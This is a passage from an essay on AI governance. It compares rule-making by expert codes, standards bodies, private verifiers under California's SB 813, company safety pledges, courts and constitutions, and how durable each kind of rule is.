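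The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). If he was right, the complaint is serious, because delegated experts have only the authority the legislature gave them. The damage is limited because the code is voluntary, so a company that thinks the experts overstepped can decline to sign and follow only the Act.

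The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to enforce these duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

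Experts can revise the Code without legislators having to amend the Act, so companies' actual duties may change a good deal even if the statute remains unchanged. This spares legislators another round of bargaining over details, but fewer people will notice the changes.

### Standards that arrived late

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the AI Act relies on technical standards instead of a code. The Commission asks two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Committees made up largely of industry specialists draft a standard, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

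Some choices in a standard are moral, such as what rate of wrongful rejections is fair to credit applicants. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the committees turn requirements such as fairness and human oversight into specifications without the democratic authorization that the Act had.

The public also struggles to examine standards because standards bodies usually charge for copies. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused two non-profit groups free access to four standards on toy safety. The court's reasoning should help anyone who wants to read the AI standards once the Commission has adopted them.

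The committees have repeatedly missed their deadlines. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025, and their absence became one of the main reasons the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The committees' delays thus largely determined when those duties would apply, although no legislator had voted to give them that power. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late, but the Commission proposed a postponement instead, so the fallback gave the committees little reason to hurry.

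In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a small panel of specialists in European AI policy gave a low rating to the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessment and codes. The median rating was 2, while several other parts of EU policy had a median of 4 for importance.

### Private verifiers and SB 813

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, propose that governments license private organisations to check AI developers. They argue that governments lack technical knowledge and that companies have no democratic mandate to choose which risks the public should run. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of biological risk. Independent verification organisations would compete to develop tests, and developers would submit their models to them.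 The government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that misled it or fell behind the technology. Hadfield and Freedman compare this to the American securities industry, where a private body oversees thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal commission.

Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to do most of the work:

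- publish criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation
- write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports
- regularly review the criteria as the technology and the law change.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

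The statute does not require any developer to hire a verifier. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk, the job that Hadfield and Freedman reserve for government. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent enough to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

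CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier drafts offered developers much more. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, which could defeat an injury claim outright. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, so a court would have assumed the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature then dropped the presumption, and later dropped a planned seven-member commission that would have written safety standards. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 31 votes to 7. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the final version passed the Assembly by 67 to 6 and met no opposition in the Senate, possibly because it imposes obligations on so few people.

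Removing the legal reward for certification meant that injured people would not have to argue against a certificate the developer had paid for, but it also removed much of the developer's reason to get one. Demand for certification may have to come from insurers, customers or other laws, such as the audit duties in Illinois's statute and the FRONTIER Act.

SB 813 allows verifiers to take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this condition is not enough to ensure accurate reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private pollution auditors. The auditors hired by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group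 of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. AI audits also have no measurement equivalent to a smokestack reading that someone could recheck. Still, a developer under SB 813 can choose its own verifier and decline to rehire a strict one, much as the Gujarat plants could before the experiment. If California later makes audits compulsory, the agency could assign the verifiers itself.

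### Rules that companies write for themselves

A company that writes its own safety policy knows its models better than anyone else does, but it can also change the policy whenever it likes. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

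Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also believed that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards needed for very capable models, and governments had not required them of everyone. It replaced the pledge with promises to publish safety roadmaps and report regularly on risk.

Critics replied that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that the pledge was valuable only if the company kept it when doing so was hard. If a company will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, its rivals have no reason to match the promise. Rost had made a related complaint about an earlier revision, in May 2025, which outside observers also saw as a weakening. No outside body could object to that revision, demand a justification or impose any consequence.

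Anthropic's reasoning is a fairly strong argument against pausing alone. It also supports a rule that binds every developer, which the company has since asked for. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing and for government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The pledge still failed as a commitment. Majone argued that people cannot rely on a promise its maker can cancel, and Anthropic cancelled this one.

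The pledge still lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's executive order on AI. Companies also keep making new promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accepted ten principles drafted by a British nonprofit.

### One author's ratings

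Rost compares these arrangements on six dimensions from political theory: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop a system), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether decisions are made at the lowest effective level) and resilience. He rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on every dimension. The table gives the ratings for two of the six dimensions.

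| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Main reason for the legitimacy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Strained | Strained | Judges cannot check a secret method |
| Federal approval of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Qualified outsiders can review the evidence |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Confusing risk categories; standards written by private bodies |
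| International nuclear inspections, as a possible model for AI | Adequate | Strong | States consented by treaty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Ministers created it without a statute |
| Companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Companies define the risks and judge themselves |

Rost rated none of the six arrangements as strong on legitimacy. He designed the framework, chose the cases and assigned all 36 ratings himself, and he says another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline ones. He also points out that the arrangements for the most capable AI are mostly the weakest in design, so the sample cannot show whether the strain on legitimacy comes from advanced AI or from weak institutions.

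The choice of standard matters at least as much as the choice of rater. Rost judges legitimacy by whether people subject to a decision get public reasons they could reasonably accept, a standard close to Habermas's. The AI Act does worse on that test than American medical-device approval, even though Rost calls the Act the most democratically authorized AI regulation in the world. Someone who started from equal votes, as Waldron does, might well reverse that ranking. The failing mark for company commitments is the most secure, because they would rate higher under hardly any of the theories discussed earlier.

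### Capture, revolving doors and blame

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over a rule-maker that the rules serve the industry. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and lobbying papers to investigate the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). They also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

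These critics all wanted a stricter code, and unequal access does not prove that the companies got the text they wanted. Meta lobbied hard against a draft and still refused to sign the final version. But the complaint about access matters even if the text is good, since Schmidt's throughput standard concerns the process itself. One remedy is to publish every meeting and conflict of interest and give civil society groups the same access as companies. Another is to guarantee those groups seats. In November 2026 the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act elected two co-chairs, one for commercial members and one for the rest.

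Revolving doors are a particular risk in AI because few people can test frontier models and the developers pay very well. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed together with SB 813, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, forbids anyone not on the register to sell the audits the act covers. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The legislature's digest of the final act mentions no waiting period. A long ban might have discouraged skilled people from becoming auditors, but without one, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

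The third problem is that each institution can pass responsibility to another. If one of the Code's deadlines is badly chosen, the experts can say that the Commission approved it, the Commission can say that independent experts wrote it, and the companies can say that they followed it. The simplest safeguard is to require one public body, answerable to elected politicians, to formally adopt each code or standard, review it on a fixed date and explain any failure. That body would also need its own means of checking developers' claims. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

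SB 813 is clearer about who oversees the verifiers. They report every year to the agency and the legislature, and the agency can remove a bad one. But SB 813 gives nobody power over a developer that never hires a verifier.

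## Rules made by courts

A developer that never hires a verifier can still be sued by people its product injures. Courts hear these suits and also decide whether the rules that legislatures and agencies write are lawful. They make rules in both kinds of case, but they cannot choose the subject or the timing because they have to wait for somebody to bring a dispute.

### How a judgment becomes a rule

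In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The student killed her, and her parents sued.

No statute covered the facts of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), so the California Supreme Court applied the general law of negligence. That law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, but they usually have no duty to protect someone from a third person. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

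Later judges can use a court's published reasons to work out how far a rule extends. Courts in many other states adopted versions of California's rule that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients may harm, while the Supreme Court of Texas rejected it in 1999. California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985, mostly to cases where a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

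The psychotherapist's duty to warn is now at issue in AI cases, in suits over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that on November 18 OpenAI asked a federal court in California not to hold it to that duty. If the court did hold OpenAI to it, developers would have a reporting duty that no legislature wrote. However, a federal trial judge's reading of California law would not bind the state's own courts, and trial rulings bind only the parties. An appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts below it, and the Supreme Court's reading of federal law binds every court in the country.

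Besides creating duties through liability, courts can remove them by blocking statutes. They normally do this by ordering officials not to enforce the statute, so its text stays in the code. Some old abortion laws therefore became enforceable again when the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. In April 2024, Arizona's supreme court held that prosecutors could enforce a ban from 1864, and the legislature repealed it within weeks.

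Legislatures can change a court-made liability rule with an ordinary statute, as California's did with the therapist's duty. But if a court blocks a federal statute as unconstitutional, Congress cannot restore it by passing it again. A constitutional amendment could override the ruling, but the usual route requires the approval of two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states. A constitutional ruling by five justices is therefore harder to undo than any statute Congress passes.

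### The quarrel over judicial review

When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, it overrides representatives whom current voters elected, and those voters cannot remove the justices. The law professor Alexander Bickel called this the counter-majoritarian difficulty in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He still supported this power because he thought judges had the time and insulation from politics to consider lasting principles that legislators neglect under pressure. To limit the damage, he recommended what he called the passive virtues, which meant often deciding cases on narrow grounds, such as who may sue or when, and letting the political argument mature.

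Five years earlier the political scientist Robert Dahl had argued that the difficulty was smaller than it looked. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so the Court seldom resisted a lasting national majority for long. This is less reassuring for a majority within a single state, which has little influence on who sits on the Court.

Waldron's case for legislatures rests mainly on equal votes, but he also doubts that judges reason better about rights. He compares *Roe* with the British House of Commons debate on abortion law in 1966. In his reading, the members of Parliament argued directly about the moral status of the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women, while the American judges spent most of their opinion on precedent and legal history. His argument requires legislatures to be in good working order, so it does not defend the southern legislatures that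 kept Black citizens from voting. It is also not an objection to the British arrangement, in which judges may declare a statute incompatible with human rights but must go on applying it.

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Freedom's Law* (1996) that a majority has authority over people only if the community treats them as equal members, which requires at least a vote, free speech and equal concern for their interests. He therefore denied that democracy means majority rule. A court that strikes down a statute violating one of these conditions does not, in his view, make the country less democratic, because the majority had no right to pass it. Since courts and legislatures can both misjudge the conditions, Dworkin concluded that a country should give the last word to whichever institution is more likely to get the answer right.

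Waldron replies that people disagree about the conditions too. When five judges outvote four on what equality demands, citizens lose a say in a question that concerns them, even if the five are right. This seems correct, but it shows only that judicial review involves a loss, and Dworkin could accept this and hold that the benefit is sometimes greater. They still disagree about how good courts are at identifying rights, and about whether anyone can judge this without first assuming an answer about the rights themselves.

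Dworkin's defence of judicial review works best for people whom a legislature has silenced or shut out. An AI company with money and lobbyists fits that description poorly. But a rule on what software may produce also affects its users, some of whom may have a real claim to free speech.

### *Roe*, *Dobbs* and the charge of backlash

Critics also make the practical complaint that constitutional rulings end political arguments too early, the losers organise against the rulings, and the settlements collapse. *Roe* is the standard example.

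In January 1973, seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices struck down a Texas law that allowed abortion only to save the woman's life. They held that the Constitution protected a woman's choice to have an abortion, but that the state's power to regulate it grew over three stages of pregnancy. The ruling immediately made most states' abortion laws wholly or partly unenforceable. In 1992, the Court dropped the three stages but kept the right to an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. In June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, five justices overruled both decisions and returned the question to elected legislatures.

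Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, complained in a 1992 lecture that *Roe* had "prolonged divisiveness and deferred stable settlement of the issue." She thought legislatures had been moving towards reform on their own.

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) argues, using figures on abortion and school desegregation, that courts achieve little without help from the other branches. Legal abortions rose from fewer than 25,000 in 1969 to nearly 600,000 in 1972, because New York, California and a few other states had loosened their laws. They rose again to about 745,000 in 1973, the year of *Roe v. Wade*, so most of that growth came before the ruling. A decade after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.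 After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and tied federal money to desegregation, the share rose above 90 percent by 1972–73. The abortion totals are weaker evidence about states whose legislatures were not loosening their laws, where *Roe* probably mattered most.

Michael Klarman agrees that *Brown* desegregated few southern schools at first, but thinks it had large indirect effects. In *How Brown Changed Race Relations* (1994), he argues that the ruling ruined moderate southern politicians and helped elect men who promised total resistance. Their police then attacked peaceful marchers on national television, and the outrage in the North helped pass the civil rights laws. He later applied the same argument to same-sex marriage. Massachusetts's highest court ruled for it in November 2003, and voters in 13 states approved constitutional bans the next year. Klarman suggests that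 such rulings draw attention to an issue, anger people who resent interference by judges, and bring changes in a different order than the political process would have produced.

Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel's *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (2011) challenged the view that the Supreme Court's ruling caused the political split over abortion. Opponents of legal abortion, led by the Catholic Church, were already organised before the ruling and were winning. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to restore its old ban, and only the governor's veto stopped it. That November, voters in Michigan and North Dakota rejected looser laws. Republican strategists had begun urging President Nixon to use the issue to attract Catholic Democrats. Yet in a Gallup poll that year, 68 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats would have left the decision to a woman and her doctor. Republican voters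 did not become more opposed to abortion than Democratic voters until well over a decade after *Roe*, which counts against the claim that the ruling itself divided them.

Greenhouse and Siegel show that reform by a legislature can also provoke a backlash. They cannot show how much *Roe* added to the backlash, because nobody can observe the 1970s without the ruling. *Dobbs* returned abortion policy to the political process, and it too provoked a reaction. Six weeks later, voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, by 59 percent to 41.

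Other rulings won acceptance despite initial public hostility. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Court unanimously struck down bans on interracial marriage, which 16 states still had. A year later, Gallup found that 73 percent of Americans disapproved of such marriages and 20 percent approved. By 2021, 94 percent approved, and no serious campaign to reverse the ruling had appeared. One reason may be that opponents had only to tolerate other people's marriages. Opponents of abortion believed that *Roe* allowed the killing of children, and they continued to oppose it.

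*Roe* is also an odd example of a rule that did not last, because its core survived for 49 years, more than twice as long as the national speed limit and about 40 times as long as Biden's executive order on AI. It did not end the argument over abortion, but most statutes on subjects people care about this much have not ended debate either.

### How firmly precedent holds

The Supreme Court seldom overrules itself. David Schultz (2022), in *Constitutional Precedent in US Supreme Court Reasoning*, counts 145 reversals of constitutional precedents among 25,544 decisions between 1789 and 2020, or about 0.6 percent. As with executive orders, the figure is low partly because nobody wanted to undo many of the decisions. The Court can also remove much of a precedent's effect without overruling it, as it partly did with *Roe* in 1992.

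In *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2001), James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford used a survival model much like those for agencies and statutes, and found that the risk of overruling grew with the ideological distance between the justices who set a precedent and the sitting justices. The survival of a constitutional ruling therefore depends on appointments much as that of an executive order depends on elections, though the effect is slower. Age offers limited protection. Within about four years, the Court overruled *Roe* after 49 years, *Chevron* after 40 and *Humphrey's Executor* after 91.

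Courts have no police force or budget of their own, so they need other officials to obey them. The political scientist James Gibson distinguishes approval of the US Supreme Court's rulings from institutional support, the belief that the Court should keep its powers even when people dislike how it uses them. Earlier work by Gibson and Gregory Caldeira found that this support held up after the Court ended the disputed presidential election of 2000. In *Losing Legitimacy* (2024), Gibson found that *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion ruling, reduced it considerably, perhaps to an unprecedented degree. Officials have nevertheless followed the decision, which suggests that a ruling can remain in force for at least four years despite considerable damage to the court's perceived legitimacy.

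### What judges have decided about AI laws

Most of the AI rulings so far concern when officials may enforce a law, and not whether the law is valid.

| Ruling | Result | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal trial court, August 2025 | Struck down two California laws on election deepfakes | The rule, subject to appeal |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law, federal appeals court, February 2026 | Refused to block the law during the case | Timing |
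| *xAI v. Weiser*, federal trial court, April 2026 | Barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law for now | Timing, by agreement |
| *xAI v. Ellison*, federal trial court, September 2026 | Refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" | Timing |
| *xAI v. Ellison*, federal appeals court, October 2026 | Blocked the ban during the appeal | Timing |

In *Kohls*, the court struck down one law because it violated free speech, and the other because a federal statute protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

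xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's original AI Act on April 9, 2026. The National Law Review sets out its four constitutional arguments:

- Free speech: the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's view of fairness, and to make disclosures it did not want to make.
- Interstate commerce: the law covered any system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever its developer built it, and imposed costs far beyond any local benefit.
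- Vagueness: terms such as "reasonable care" did not tell developers what to do.
- Equal protection: the law exempted systems that discriminate in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued only that the law violates equal protection. In its view, a developer that must remove statistical differences between groups will end up treating individuals differently by race or sex, for example when they compete for one job. If a court accepted that argument, many other anti-discrimination rules would be at risk. xAI's speech argument could threaten even more rules, because it could apply to almost any safety rule that changes what a model will answer.

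SB 53's duty to report incidents within 15 days would be harder to challenge in court. It compels speech, but the Supreme Court has long given states more room to require businesses to disclose plain facts. An opponent might have a better chance arguing that the duty is too vague, since the law's definition of an incident depends partly on whether a risk was "materially" higher.

No judge has ruled on any of xAI's arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a delay in enforcement. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* says both sides had requested it. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the delay covers the old law and any replacement. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Apparently, companies could never face action from the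 attorney general over those violations, even after that period ends.

According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the law that replaced the original in May drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the target of most of xAI's complaint. Its main duties begin on January 1, 2027. Colorado adopted the detailed regulations in November, giving xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that the company may decide not to. If it does ask, the law could take effect while the attorney general still cannot enforce it.

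### A nearly unanimous law on hold

Minnesota's ban bars companies from letting users turn a real person's photograph into a realistic nude or sexual image. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The ban passed 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*) and became law on May 7, 2026. xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect, arguing that the ban was an overbroad restriction on speech. The Justice Department supported the company in this case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

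A party that wants a court to block a law before trial normally has to address four questions: whether it is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision in the meantime, and what the public interest favours. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank decided the last three against xAI, which had asked him to block Minnesota's AI nudification law. He reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he left the first question open, without deciding whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and might return to the merits later.

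Bickel would probably have approved of this restraint. Frank also counted it in the state's favour that it had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously". Waldron's readers may like that, but Dworkin's will object that free speech rights exist partly for cases where nearly everybody wants to ban something.

On September 9 Frank refused to suspend the ban while xAI appealed (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). The company then asked the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit to suspend it. xAI disputed the finding of delay and said Grok already had "rigorous protections" against such images, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. On October 2 the appeals court put the ban on hold until it decides the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification"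 ban* describes the order as a single sentence with no explanation.

The missing explanation matters because the same court gave reasons in a similar case in February. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months. The judges may think three months is a reasonable wait, or that xAI has a strong free-speech claim, but other states considering a similar ban cannot tell which. Judges usually defend their authority by pointing to their published reasons, and this order has none. The ban xAI challenged had the support of all but one of the voting legislators and was enforceable for about nine weeks.

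### A chatbot as a product

The leading liability case against an AI developer began after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google for negligence and for making a defective product, among other claims.

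In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped build its models into the app. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the companies had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

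In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The ruling in *Garcia* therefore decided a procedural question, whether the claims could go forward. Other judges may find Judge Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. AEI lists the questions that remain open: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, how a family can prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

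The law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974 why this happens. A company that expects many similar suits can settle the ones it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so precedents gradually come to favour it. A grieving family has only one case and good reason to accept a settlement. The rules courts make in liability cases may therefore be milder than the injuries justify, and when a case settles, the public never learns what a jury would have decided.

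State attorneys general also bring many cases, so they can consider how one case will affect the next. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in a court of its own state, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, stress that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and compare many of the claims with those that states had settled with Meta in August. The eight courts could still interpret their states' consumer laws differently. OpenAI could avoid that by agreeing to one set of design changes for all eight states, which it would then have to follow even though no judge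 had decided that the law required them.

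## What changes when AI rules have no founding text

AI has no founding text, meaning a higher-ranking text that sets out who may make rules on the subject, by what procedure and within what limits. People who make or apply AI rules routinely rely on legal texts written for other purposes. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used consumer laws that legislators had written mostly with shops, lenders and advertisers in mind. US judges ask whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, and federal officials look for power over AI models in the Communications Act, which covers telephones and radio. The EU regulates hiring software under its power to create a single market.

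National constitutions still apply to AI rules that have no founding text of their own. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which easily covers frontier developers. It leaves the states a general power to protect their residents, and the First Amendment limits both powers. These provisions already serve some of the purposes of a founding text for AI, although they were written long before AI existed.

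### What a founding text does

A founding text can do five separate things:

- It authorises a rule-maker, so officials can show people who dislike a rule where the power to make it came from.
- It divides powers, for example between a national government and its states, or between those who write a rule and those who enforce it.
- It gives judges and officials words to be faithful to.
- It entrenches a few basic choices against the next majority.
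- It gives opponents a common reference, so they can argue about what one document means instead of which document counts.

Legislatures lose the least when AI rules have no founding text. Voters elect them to deal with whatever comes up, so few people deny that California's legislature may require incident reports. But SB 53, which requires them, is an ordinary statute, and no higher law stops the next legislature from amending or repealing it.

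An agency needs only an ordinary statute to regulate AI. Without one, it has to stretch older laws to cover the new subject, as the FCC did with net neutrality. A constitutional provision could also protect the leaders of an agency that enforces rules from dismissal, which an ordinary statute probably cannot do since *Slaughter*.

Expert bodies depend for their authority on whoever gave them their task. The specialists who wrote the EU's Code of Practice could cite the AI Act, and Meta could accuse them of exceeding it. A committee with no such text can appeal only to its own reputation.

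Courts probably lose the most without a founding text, because people are expected to obey them on the grounds that they apply words somebody else chose. When those words were written about something other than AI, judges have to reason by analogy. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls this the "analogy trap" and describes how governments reach different rules depending on whether they treat AI as a product, as infrastructure or as an online platform. Similarly, US officials treat Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for trading rules.

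Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that reasoning by analogy is normal and often works, but they propose a more contentious remedy. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and design checks and balances among the four. They mean this as a description of what the systems do, and claim nothing about consciousness. But voters can remove a government and victims can sue a company, and neither group has a comparable way to hold an AI system to account. A founding text that adopted this plan might make it harder to establish which people have to answer for a failure.

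Specific words in a constitution may also matter less to whether a ruling lasts than courts' critics suppose. *Loving* has lasted even though the Constitution never mentions interracial marriage, just as it never mentions abortion, which was a complaint of *Roe*'s opponents.

### How long constitutions last

A constitution outranks statutes but may not outlast them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006. New constitutions had replaced 518, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The Dominican Republic alone had written 29 since 1844.

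The same three researchers' book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The publisher's description says "nine years", but this is presumably a misprint, since the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones also cites 19 from the book. The abstract of another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years. A simple average would be lower if it treated constitutions still in force as if they had already ended.

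A median of 19 years can be converted into a hazard rate. If the hazard h were the same every year, the share of constitutions surviving t years would be exp(−ht). Setting that share to one half at 19 years gives:

h = ln 2 / 19 ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6 percent a year

At that rate, 69 percent of constitutions would last 10 years, 16 percent would last 50 and fewer than 3 percent would last 100. Constitutions therefore look only slightly more durable than new American federal programs. The comparison overstates even this small advantage, because it counts amended constitutions as survivors but not substantially changed programs.

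Wars and regime changes make a constitution far more likely to end in some years than in others, and about half of all replacement constitutions came into force within three years of a regime change. The risk also varies greatly between countries. Jones argues that constitution-writing has slowed considerably in some parts of the world since the middle of the twentieth century. A single rate averages over these differences, so it describes constitutions as a group better than it predicts how long any one of them will last.

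Elkins and colleagues explain why constitutions end by starting with a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution obstructs. She can obey it, change it through amendment or a favorable interpretation, or suspend or replace it. She is more likely to obey if other people will punish a breach, and she has less reason to discard the whole document if it is easy to amend. They found that constitutions last longer when many groups take part in adopting them and when the text is flexible and detailed. They estimate that such features can add decades.

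Norway's constitution of 1814 is a good example of flexibility, since Norwegians have amended it hundreds of times. The US Constitution, the only older one still in force, is an awkward exception. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports the complaint of Ginsburg and Melton that a small group of men who ignored their instructions adopted it, without much detail, and made it extremely hard to change. (Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper.)

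The result on participation comes closest so far to supporting Abiri's claim that durable policy depends on recognition. People who helped adopt a constitution may regard it as theirs and defend it. But a record of who took part does not show what people believed, and a country calm enough to consult widely might keep almost any constitution longer.

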